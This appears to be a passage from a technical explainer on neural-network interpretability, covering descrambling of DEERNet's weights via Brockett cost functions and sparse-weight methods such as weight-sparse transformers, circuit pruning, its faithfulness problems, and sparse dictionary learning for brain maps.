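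‖DPS‖² = tr(P^T D^T D P SS^T)

Functions of the form tr(P^T A P B), with symmetric A and B, are called Brockett cost functions, and mathematicians use them in problems such as matching the nodes of two graphs. Here D^T D depends only on the number of units. Its eigenvectors t_1, t_2, … are patterns across the units, ordered from smoothest to roughest, and the eigenvalue ω_i measures the roughness of t_i. SS^T depends on the network and the data. Its eigenvectors u_1, u_2, … are the principal components of the preactivations, ordered from strongest to weakest, and the eigenvalue θ_j² is the strength of u_j.

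Let T and U be the matrices with these eigenvectors as columns. Any P can then take the form T R U^T, where R is another rotation or reflection, and the objective becomes

Σ R_ij² ω_i θ_j², with the sum running over all i and j

The numbers R_ij² add up to 1 in every row and every column, so they describe how P distributes each component over the patterns. Splitting a component between several patterns never beats the best one-to-one pairing, which matches the strongest component with the smoothest pattern, the second strongest with the second smoothest, and so on. That pairing corresponds to R = I, so a minimiser is

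P = T U^T

Sule and colleagues prove this differently. They allow reflections, whereas Amey and colleagues use only rotations. This doesn't affect the minimum, because reversing the sign of one column of U turns a reflection into a rotation without changing the value being minimised.

For four units in a ring, D^T D has eigenvalues 0, 4, 4 and 16. The table pairs the corresponding eigenvectors with four components of strengths 10, 4, 1 and 0.1.

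| Strength of the component | Pattern it becomes | Roughness of the pattern | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 16 | 1.6 |

The total is 21.6, while the reverse pairing costs 180.

The patterns in the second column are the same for every network. In any layer and for any data, the principal components of the descrambled signals are the columns of T. The strongest component before descrambling could be activity in a single unit, (1, 0, 0, 0), or an alternating pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, and descrambling would turn either one into the constant pattern. Replacing D with a matrix that favours another set of orthogonal patterns would produce those patterns instead.

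### Many solutions to one problem

The formula has more than one solution. Each u_j can change sign, which gives 16 solutions in the example. The two middle patterns are equally rough, so they can also be rotated into each other, which slides the wave around the ring. A ring of 80 units has 39 such pairs, one for each frequency between the constant pattern and the fastest alternation, and each pair can slide independently.

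Amey and colleagues found that 100 separately trained copies of DEERNet differed in circular shifts, overall signs and the phases of frequency components, as the formula predicts. Descrambling would also have produced waves along the hidden axis in 100 unrelated networks, so only the copies' agreement in other respects is evidence that a pattern belongs to the network.

The amount of data also matters. Sule and colleagues prove that, if no two components have the same strength, there are minimisers that converge to a fixed limit as the number of training inputs grows. Their error bound is inversely proportional to the smallest gap between strengths, so telling apart components of nearly equal strength takes the most data.

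### From smooth signals to a smooth matrix

The result so far concerns the signals PS, but readers usually look at the matrix PW. To extend the result to PW, Sule and colleagues assume that the layer's inputs are isotropic, meaning that they have zero mean, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also assume that the layer has at least as many inputs as outputs and that the singular values of W are distinct.

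For such inputs, SS^T divided by the number of examples approaches WW^T, whose eigenvectors are the output directions U in the decomposition W = U Σ V^T. The descrambled matrix is then

PW = T U^T U Σ V^T = T Σ V^T

T, a fixed set of sine-like waves, has replaced the layer's own output directions. Only the gains Σ and the input directions V still carry information about the layer, and an ordinary SVD gives both without descrambling.

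This derivation does not require training. A matrix of random numbers almost certainly has distinct singular values, so descrambling would give it the same waves on its output side. Since hidden units have no natural order, one could fairly defend the waves as a convention for drawing the matrix, but that defence rules out treating them as a discovery.

The convention can also mislead. Suppose a layer's weight matrix is D itself, for four units in a ring with isotropic inputs. This layer is readable without descrambling, since it removes constant signals, multiplies slow waves by −2 and multiplies alternating signals by −4. Descrambling nevertheless reduces its roughness from 288 to 32 by presenting the alternating component, which is the strongest, as a constant. A reader of the descrambled matrix would see an alternating input produce a constant output and conclude that the layer converts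 high frequencies into low ones, although it does not shift any frequency.

This layer is a convolution, in which each output is the same weighted sum of nearby inputs. Sule and colleagues conclude that descrambling a convolution merely permutes the neurons. But their formula for this case, P = T Π^T T^T, where Π is a permutation, generally reorders the waves rather than the individual neurons.

Real inputs are seldom isotropic, so Sule and colleagues also consider a signal buried in isotropic noise, which is closer to DEERNet's situation. As the noise grows, the descrambled matrix approaches the same form, T Σ V^T, with an error proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio.

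### Two linear layers and the random start

Training enters the analysis through a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear function between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had shown that, under certain conditions, one can write down the weights of such a network at every moment of training:

W1 = R Λ1 V^T and W2 = B Λ2 R^T

V and B contain input and output directions from the training data. The gains in the diagonal matrices Λ1 and Λ2 change during training, but the rotation R keeps its random initial value. The result requires very small gradient steps, initial weights that already have this form, and inputs whose principal directions match the directions that best predict the targets. Sule and colleagues cite simulations in which small departures from the last condition did little harm.

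Descrambling the outputs of each layer turns the two matrices into

T Λ1 V^T and T Λ2 R^T

The first matrix reflects the data through V, while the second reflects the random initialisation through R and no longer contains B, the side that the data had ordered. Interpreting the second matrix's rows would therefore mean interpreting the random numbers from which training started.

Amey and colleagues avoided this mistake in DEERNet by descrambling the inputs of the second layer and leaving its outputs alone. In the linear model, the first layer's descrambler is P = T R^T, and moving its inverse into the second matrix gives

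W2 P^-1 = B Λ2 R^T R T^T = B Λ2 T^T

R has disappeared and B is intact, but the input directions are now the waves in T. Amey and colleagues found distorted sine waves in the input directions, which they took for separate frequency channels. In the linear model, the criterion would put sine waves there whatever the layers computed.

The actual procedure for DEERNet's second layer differed a little, since it minimised the roughness of the activations A and of the weights W2 together. The sum is another Brockett function:

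‖DPA‖² + ‖DPW2^T‖² = tr(P^T D^T D P (AA^T + W2^T W2))

The solution therefore turns the eigenvectors of AA^T + W2^T W2 into waves. The input singular vectors of W2 become exact waves if the activations and the weights have the same principal directions in the same order, and distorted waves if these differ slightly. Amey and colleagues attribute the distortion to imperfect training, but a slight mismatch would also explain it. The near-perfect waves suggest that the second layer responds most strongly to roughly the directions in which the first layer's activations vary most, which is a modest but real finding about the network.

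### What the criterion cannot produce

Because rotations preserve length, every input wave f satisfies

‖PWf‖ = ‖Wf‖

The layer therefore responds to each input frequency with the same strength before and after descrambling. Amey and colleagues claim that DEERNet's first layer suppresses high frequencies and a narrow band around zero. Both claims concern this response, and one could check them on the raw matrix, so these two filters belong to the network.

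The output frequencies are less certain. Sule and colleagues computed P for DEERNet's first layer in four ways and measured how much of the matrix's norm lay outside the low output frequencies, from −10 to 10.

| How P was computed | Share of the norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 0.786 |
| Gradient search starting from P = I | 0.059 |
| Gradient search starting from P = T | 0.054 |
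| Gradient search with D^T D replaced by its eigenvalues | 0.076 |
| Eigendecomposition | 0.0097 |

The four versions of P looked quite different, but the descrambled matrices were nearly identical. This can happen if the versions differ mainly in directions along which the layer's outputs hardly vary. The eigendecomposition gave the sharpest band, and Sule and colleagues recommend it over the gradient search that Amey and colleagues used.

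Because the four methods agree, a reader's conclusions don't depend on which of the many solutions is chosen. The pattern could still be an artefact, since all four minimise the same objective, which favours low output frequencies. Some concentration in the band is therefore inevitable. But for a random matrix with 80 outputs, 256 inputs and isotropic data, the formula T Σ V^T would still leave more than half of the norm outside the band. DEERNet leaves a much smaller share outside, which means that its gains fall off steeply and about 20 directions account for nearly all of the norm. This steep fall-off is a property of the trained layer, although the singular values show it just as well.

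### The check against the physics

Sule and colleagues asked how far the first layer's filter could be an artefact of D or of the training data. They treated DEERNet as the two-layer linear network above, with input x = Kz + noise, where z is the distance distribution and K is a matrix version of γ(r, t), the kernel that converts distances into oscillations. If the entries of z are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the principal directions of the input are the eigenvectors of KK^T. Under the theory, the input directions V of the trained first layer should match these eigenvectors.

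The test compares two sets of vectors, one from the physical formula and the other from an SVD of the trained weights. The team plotted the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each set, and the same cubic streaks appeared in both plots, with more noise in the network's. Both sets were obtained without descrambling and neither involves P or D, so the criterion cannot have produced the match.

The evidence has weaknesses. The comparison is visual, with no measure of agreement and no untrained network for reference. DEERNet also has a tanh between its layers, and neighbouring values of a distance distribution are correlated. Still, the weights showed the specific shape predicted from the kernel.

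The match also changes what the cubic curve means. Amey and colleagues took it to mean that the layer converts input frequencies into their cube roots. In the formula T Σ V^T, however, a component's output frequency depends only on its rank. The second and third strongest components have one cycle, the fourth and fifth have two, and so on. To the extent the formula fits DEERNet, the curve describes how the frequency of the input directions rises with their rank. The input directions reflect the physics, but the conversion to new frequencies may be partly a product of the ranking, as it was for the layer made from D.

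Sule and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts as a pseudo-inverse of the kernel, the best available reversal of an operation with no exact inverse. A ridge fit of z from x with penalty λ also approximately inverts the kernel. The fit is K^T (KK^T + λI)^-1, and its input directions are again the eigenvectors of KK^T. So the network seems to extract its signal along the directions that a standard regularised solution would use.

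### How much the hand-built replica adds

This helps to explain why Amey and colleagues' replica worked, and also why it adds little support to the descrambled picture. A rotation between the network's layers cancels out, so matching DEERNet's performance is not evidence for one set of hidden coordinates over another. The replica also did not test the cube root as a separate step, because a single matrix covered both the cube root and the conversion to distances.

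The team did take the approximate bands of the two filters from the descrambled weights, but these lie on the input side, where the raw matrix contains the same information. Before anyone had interpreted the network, Worswick and colleagues had already divided the task into removing noise, rejecting the background and recovering the distances, so they had reason to expect such a replica to work.

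### Polynomials from smooth data

Sule and colleagues used an eigendecomposition of the second layer's preactivations to look for the Chebyshev-like curves, which do not depend on P. The five strongest components resembled orthogonal polynomials, alternating between odd and even curves. When the team compared the components with the first 20 Chebyshev polynomials, each component overlapped mainly with polynomials of similar degree.

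A different artefact could explain the smooth pattern. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Maxwell Shinn's finding that when data are smooth in time or space, their principal components oscillate even if nothing in the data does. They warn that very different datasets can therefore yield similar components.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on nuclear physics, lists the signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. It argues that the patterns in its own networks are real because their components also show features that noise would not produce, such as a split between even and odd numbers of protons.

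The polynomials in DEERNet have no such distinguishing feature. Each component oscillates faster than the one before, as one would expect if the outputs were smooth along the distance axis. The overlap with Chebyshev polynomials is weak evidence against this explanation, because many families of smooth orthogonal curves would overlap in a similar way. Computing the principal components of the training distributions would be a useful control. If they have the same shape as the polynomials, the polynomials describe the answers that the network was trained to give and are little evidence of how it regularises the problem.

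### Limits of the method and later work

Sule and colleagues note that, because the solution takes the form of an SVD, descrambling can find only linear interpretations and examines only one layer at a time. Two ReLU units with preactivations x and −x illustrate both limits. Their outputs sum to the absolute value of x. Descrambling the preactivations turns (x, −x) into (x, x), which is as smooth as possible but hides the opposite signs on which the computation depends. The absolute value arises only from the combination of ReLU and the sum in the next layer. Sule and colleagues propose looking for other criteria and changes of coordinates beyond rotations.

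They first presented their analysis in *Emergence of the SVD as an interpretable factorization in deep learning* (Sule, Spencer and Czaja, 2023). The later version, whose title refers to the limits of explainability, appeared in *Applied and Computational Harmonic Analysis* in 2025, according to Sule's publication list. Amey and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and few people outside the group that invented descrambling appear to have used it. *An Application of Artificial Intelligence to a Linear Inverse Problem* (Keeley, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the inventors, devotes a chapter to descrambling and presents it as a way to meet one of four conditions for trusting a network, an explainable decision-making process. For that purpose, a natural next step would be to descramble an untrained DEERNet on the same signals and interpret only the patterns that are unique to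 the trained network. Researchers now use this kind of control for sparse autoencoders.

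## Sparse weight matrices

A weight matrix is sparse if most of its entries are exactly zero. Sparsity makes a matrix easier to interpret because a reader can ignore each connection whose weight is zero. If a unit has only five nonzero incoming weights, a sentence may be enough to describe it, whereas 2,000 would be too many to list. Unlike smoothness penalties, which need an order among the units they compare, sparsity also suits hidden units, which have no order, because renumbering them doesn't change the number of zeros.

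Sparsity methods mostly use two measures. L0 counts the nonzero weights, and L1 adds up the absolute values of all the weights.

### How L1 produces exact zeros

Suppose the data favour the value y for a single weight w, so that the fit minimises (w − y)² plus a penalty. With a ridge penalty λw², the solution is w = y/(1 + λ), which is closer to zero than y but reaches zero only if y is zero. With an L1 penalty λ|w|, the solution is

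w = y − λ/2 if y > λ/2, w = y + λ/2 if y < −λ/2, and w = 0 otherwise

Statisticians call this rule soft thresholding. It follows from the slopes at zero. As w starts to move from zero towards y, the misfit falls at a rate of 2|y| and the L1 penalty rises at a rate of λ. If λ is larger than 2|y|, w stays at zero. The ridge penalty is flat at zero, so a small move towards y always lowers the total. The nuclear norm removes small singular values for the same reason, because it is the L1 norm of the singular values.

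An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each nonzero weight, whatever its size. If a weight's value without the penalty is y, the fit keeps that value when y² > λ and sets the weight to zero otherwise.

| Value the data favour | Ridge, λ = 1 | L1, λ = 2 | L0, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

L1 and L0 remove the same two weights here, but L1 also shrinks each remaining weight by 1. Someone comparing the remaining L1 weights would conclude that the first effect is four times as strong as the second, although in the data it is only twice as strong. L1 also selects arbitrarily between nearly identical inputs, which a later section covers.

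The L0 penalty counts nonzero weights, so unlike L1 it does not shrink the weights that remain. It is also unaffected by the rescaling between layers that ReLU allows, which changes the L1 norm but not the number of connections. However, L0 is hard to minimise. Small changes to nonzero weights leave the count the same, so gradient descent cannot use it, and even 20 weights allow more than a million choices of which to keep.

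### Sparsity depends on the axes

Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.707, 0.707). The L2 norm stays at 1, but the L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.414 and the number of nonzero entries from one to two. A sparsity penalty can therefore favour one set of coordinates over another when the ridge penalty is the same for both.

The table gives the combined penalties on both matrices of the sum-and-difference network from the earlier sections. It compares version A with two rotated copies, with each unit rescaled to minimise the penalty.

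| Rotation of the hidden units | What the units hold | Ridge | L1 | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Sum and difference | 5.66 | 5.66 | 6 |
| 22.5° | Mixtures | 5.66 | 6.22 | 8 |
| 45° | The two inputs | 5.66 | 5.66 | 6 |

The L1 and L0 penalties are both higher for the mixtures than for the two readable versions. One readable version has a sparse first matrix and the other a sparse second matrix, but each penalty has the same total for both. So the sparsest description of a network need not be unique, even in a case this small.

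### Units that share few inputs

Sparse units can still all depend on the same few inputs, which makes it hard to say what distinguishes one from another. Xie, Zhang and Xing (2017), in *Learning Less-Overlapping Representations*, define the overlap between two units as the number of inputs both use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. This ratio has no useful gradient, so they penalise a smoother quantity:

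tr(G) − log det(G) + γ Σ|w_i|

Here w_i is the weight vector of unit i, |w_i| is its L1 norm, and G contains the inner products between all pairs of weight vectors. The first two terms are smallest when G is the identity, meaning the vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal. The penalty needs both parts, as three pairs of units show.

| Weights of the two units | First two terms | Sum of L1 norms | Overlap |
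|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | Infinite | 2 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 2 | 2.83 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

L1 alone accepts the first pair, and orthogonality alone accepts the second. Only the third pair does well on both.

Xie and colleagues tested the penalty on newsgroup posts, using the 1,000 most common words. Their model approximates each post as a combination of 50 learned vectors, each with one weight per word. The orthogonality terms alone left the overlap at 1, because every vector still had nonzero weights for every word. Combining these terms with L1 reduced the overlap more than L1 alone did. One vector then had nonzero weights only for "bible" and "moral", and another only for "crime" and "guns".

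Accuracy also improved slightly. A classifier using the resulting representation identified the newsgroup of 61.2% of test posts, compared with 60.6% with L1 alone and 59.2% with neither penalty. The evidence for readability is weaker because it consists of nine example vectors that the researchers labelled themselves. They labelled a vector with the words "crime, guns" as crime and one with "weapons, citizens" as war, so vectors with no words in common can still cover much the same topic.

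### Training a transformer with few weights

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI constrain L0 directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code with AdamW. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. Keeping half the entries, for example, turns the row (0.9, −0.05, 0.4, 0.02) into (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0), without shrinking the weights that remain. AdamW still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if its update is large enough.

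The fraction of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Activations are also restricted, with only about a quarter allowed to be nonzero at most points in the network. One part of the model stays dense, a table that predicts the next word fragment from the current one alone. Its entries are easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to encode common pairs.

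Earlier researchers had proposed a smooth approximation to L0 that ordinary gradient descent can minimise. In a comparison on a small language task, it gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity than keeping only the largest entries did. Under strong penalties it often switched off all the weights, after which the model could not learn any further.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well.

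The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the points at which a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. The edges are the nonzero weights between them. Pruning gives every node a switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation over the training data (mean ablation), so it carries no information about the current input but still passes a typical value to the rest of the network. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

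At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged task performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models by construction. Ten nodes that read from ten others can have 100 edges in a dense model but only a few in a sparse one, whatever they compute. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication, counts nodes instead. On two of its three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two did, and by a smaller margin.

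### Closing a string and counting brackets

The clearest circuit in Gao and colleagues' study closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw completely, and works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the string. The sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

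The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The team is therefore optimistic that someone could have found the mechanism by following the weights, without knowing the task in advance.

The description is nearly complete, but it treats the attention head's query, the signal that determines what the head attends to, as a constant. Fixing the query at a constant over the whole training distribution raised the loss by 0.000026 per word fragment, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147, so the simplification omits roughly a sixth of the query's contribution. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

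A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's value over all the preceding text. The average indicates nesting depth, and another head checks whether it is high enough to call for two closing brackets.

This description of the mechanism implies that the model should underestimate the depth of long nested lists. Two opening brackets among 10 word fragments give an average of 0.2, but among 40 they give only 0.05. In tests, the unpruned model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list made it close the list with too many. Dense models of similar ability also made the error on long lists. A successful prediction about the unpruned model on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than a small circuit is,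 because pruning did not optimise for such predictions.

Even so, the bracket counter is far harder to isolate than the string circuit.

| Circuit | Main channels and neurons | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 4 | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 | 283 |

The bracket count also leaves out 59 less important channels and neurons, with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. They chose these three examples because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

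### Circuits that the model may not use

A circuit can perform a task without being the part of the model that normally performs it. Pruning searches through a huge number of node combinations, and one may work only because all the other nodes are switched off. Drori looked for this problem in two-layer transformers trained on simple stories.

One test used a nonsensical task. After an opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the model contains a mechanism for the task.

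Another test used sentences with two people, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the correct pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have matched the first name. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second name and failed on same-gender sentences.

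Pruning could also change the meaning of individual nodes. In one circuit, a node that responded to male names in the complete model responded to female names after pruning. In another, an attention head that normally attended back to the person's name spread its attention evenly over the sentence.

Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, may be part of the explanation. Pruning shrinks the stream, so the final normalisation amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak nodes can then determine the answer. Fixing the scaling factors at their original values made the circuits much larger. It also improved the circuits' behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

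These results do not transfer directly to the Python circuits. Drori set inactive nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Drori also stresses that the fault lies in the pruning, not in sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs, and in early experiments this was much harder for their circuits to pass.

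A commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off to maximise the loss. A circuit that works only because its discarded nodes happen to cancel would then fail.

### Testing single weights on all kinds of text

Another way to avoid the problems of pruning is to test weights one at a time in the complete model, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. They set a single weight to zero and record where in a large collection of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then uses these places to propose 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short program. One rule might be that the current word is "import" or "from".

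To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies. Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight, 2.010 without it, and 2.001 with it restored only where the rule applies. The rule then recovers 90% of the effect. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and if it applies to no more than half of the text. A rule that selected half of the text at random would recover about 50%, so it would fail.

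With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will pass by luck, so the researchers tested each weight's best rule on new text. They used Gao and colleagues' Python transformer, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

| Test | Two sparse models | Two dense models |
|---|---|---|
| One check on new text | 17% to 35% | 5% to 9% |
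| Robust over ten separate samples | 9.6% and 15.0% | 0.4% and 1.5% |

A weight passes the robust test only if its score stays reliably above that of an uninterpretable weight across samples. This test is the better guide because about half of the variation in Pythia's scores came from which sample the researchers drew. In the sparse models, 85% to 90% of the variation reflected real differences between weights. The abstract of the study's fuller version gives rates of 12% to 31% for the sparse models. Both figures are higher than the robust rates, so they must come from a less strict test.

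The absolute rates also depend on the language model that proposes the rules. Changing that model moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

Drori's two models seem to offer the fairest comparison, since they share their training data and number of layers. However, Drori lists a width of 128 for the dense model and widths from 1,024 to 4,096 for the sparse models, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the dense model as having the same architecture as the sparse one. The dense model therefore has far fewer units to divide its concepts among, and the robust rates of 9.6% and 1.5% reflect the combined effect of width and sparsity. Designers also get this combined effect in practice, because sparse training makes wide models possible with few weights.

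Reading single weights can add detail to a description of a neuron. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Separate weights matter for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Another weight, which helps to close strings, failed badly when the rules could refer only to the current word fragment, but passed when they could also refer to the previous eight. Some weights that fail may therefore have a clear role that the rules cannot express. A rule that passes shows when a weight matters but does not explain what the weight computes.

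### What sparse training costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. One reason is that the 0.1% of weights that remain are scattered irregularly, while graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits for multiplying such blocks can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

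Training also has to compute updates for all the weights, including the zeroed ones, to decide which should return. The gradual thinning adds computation because the matrices are still far from sparse for much of the first half of training. Many neurons also become permanently inactive, which wastes part of the network. The team thinks some of these inefficiencies can be reduced but does not expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

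The resulting networks are not completely readable either. In the circuits for harder tasks, several nodes often share a concept, and these nodes take part in other tasks too, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of sharing may be useful to the network however sparse it is, or that the models may still be too narrow, with thousands of units compared with millions in sparse autoencoders.

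Many nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate, so explaining when they are active is not enough. Replacing each node's activation with one of two values worked for some tasks but not for others. In the bracket counter, for example, one node has separate levels for no list, a simple list and a nested list. Allowing more nonzero weights generally made this replacement work better but made circuits larger, so two reasonable measures of interpretability favour opposite changes in sparsity.

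### Whether any penalty strength is right

A participant in the online discussion *Insofar as you’ve missed reality’s ontology* makes a more general objection to such methods, arguing that a weak sparsity penalty leaves a network about as messy as before, while a strong one prevents it from learning well. The main evidence that a strong penalty impairs learning is the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power required. The same participant allows that careful tuning might find a useful middle ground, and that a penalty need not hurt if it matches the real structure of the problem. Such a penalty would help training and also make the network easier to interpret.

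One of the researchers behind the sparse transformers replied that the estimate of the method's inefficiency is pessimistic, because the team had focused on making the method work and had put little effort into making it efficient. The researcher expects the gap to shrink but not to close, and thinks a readable model 100 times behind the best ones would still be very valuable, as an interpretable GPT-3 would be. The researcher also argues that progress does not require guessing the right structure exactly. Sparse activations are a crude guess but already give more readable units than ordinary neurons, and requiring sparse connections as well makes the circuits simpler still.

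The experiments partly support both sides. Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss, which is consistent with the objection. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant reduced both circuit size and loss. A designer can therefore change width as well as penalty strength, but wider networks require more computing power. The team also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

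*Less-Overlapping Representations* shows that a sparsity penalty can improve both readability and accuracy on a small problem, where it also prevents overfitting. Large language models are trained on far more data and are less likely to overfit, so they would benefit less from such a penalty.

Zero weights leave no doubt about which connections exist. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a post by a member of the OpenAI team, points out that other methods can encourage sparse interactions between readable units, but sparse weights guarantee them. Sparse weights rule out interference weights, which are misleading connections like the one between "IN" and "utions" in the first section. The post describes the need to train new models as a drawback that the team accepts in return for this guarantee.

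### Sparse descriptions of existing networks

To apply their method to an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges, one before each attention block and each fully connected block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values, and a decoder, which is a linear map back.

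The training objective rewards accurate conversion in both directions. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in hybrid runs, where one model processes the first layers and the other takes over at a bridge. This pushes the sparse model to perform similar computations to the dense model layer by layer.

To edit a dense model, the team changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, converted the change with the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, for whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments show that the sparse channel corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to compute it.

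Other researchers try to avoid sparse training. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) decompose the weights of a trained dense transformer instead of training a second model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether a new set of units is always necessary. They find that neurons in the fully connected layers of ordinary language models give descriptions as sparse as those of sparse autoencoders, and trace circuits through these neurons.

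In *Extracting Universal Representations of Cognition across Brain-Imaging Studies*, Mensch, Mairal and colleagues (2018) compare sparsity during and after training on the same problem. They trained a linear network on about 40,000 brain maps from 35 experiments to predict what each person had been doing. The first layer summarises a map as activity in several hundred known brain networks. The second layer, L, combines these into 128 numbers that all the experiments share, and a separate third layer for each experiment makes the prediction.

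The rows of L should show which brain networks work together, but the network is linear, so L can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without changing the network's output if the third layers compensate. Mensch and colleagues first tried to make L sparse and non-negative during training and report a strong loss of accuracy, without giving a figure. They then trained the network 100 times without these constraints. The individual rows were hard to interpret, but the space they spanned was nearly the same each time. 128 directions captured 96% of the variation among all 12,800 rows, even when the runs started from different random weights.

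The team stacked the 100 matrices and looked for a single sparse, non-negative L̄ whose rows could reproduce all of them as closely as possible:

minimise ½‖L̃ − K L̄‖² + λ‖K‖²

L̃ is the stack, and K contains the coefficients that rebuild it from L̄. Every entry of L̄ must be non-negative, and the L1 norm of each row can be at most 1. The team then fitted new third layers to L̄. Many rows now matched recognisable functions, such as hand movement or language. Together with a starting point based on known brain networks, this step raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 percentage points instead of lowering it.

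A likely reason for the difference is that the constraints no longer interfere with the search for the right space and only determine the axes within it. Some of the gain probably comes from combining 100 runs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty's timing. The method also relies on the network being linear, because the third layers could not compensate for a change of axes if a nonlinear function followed L.

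The starting point also affected the interpretation. When the team started from random weights instead of known brain networks, some rows combined scattered regions with no evident connection. The team considers these combinations artefacts of the random start. The final networks therefore look familiar partly because the search began from known ones.

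## Sparse activations and sparse dependence between layers

Activations and the dependence between layers can be sparse, as well as weights. Activations, the signals that a matrix produces, are sparse if most of them are zero for a typical input. Dependence is sparse if each output of a block of layers responds to only a few of the block's inputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂y_i/∂x_j, measures this. For a single matrix y = Wx, the Jacobian is W, so sparse weights and sparse dependence are the same thing, but they can differ in a block with two or more matrices.

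Let H be the matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). H has no zeros, but it equals the product BA, where half the entries of A and half the entries of B are zero. A has rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, −1), and B has rows (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). H multiplied by itself is four times the identity.

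| Block | Input | Output | Zero weights | Inputs that each output depends on |
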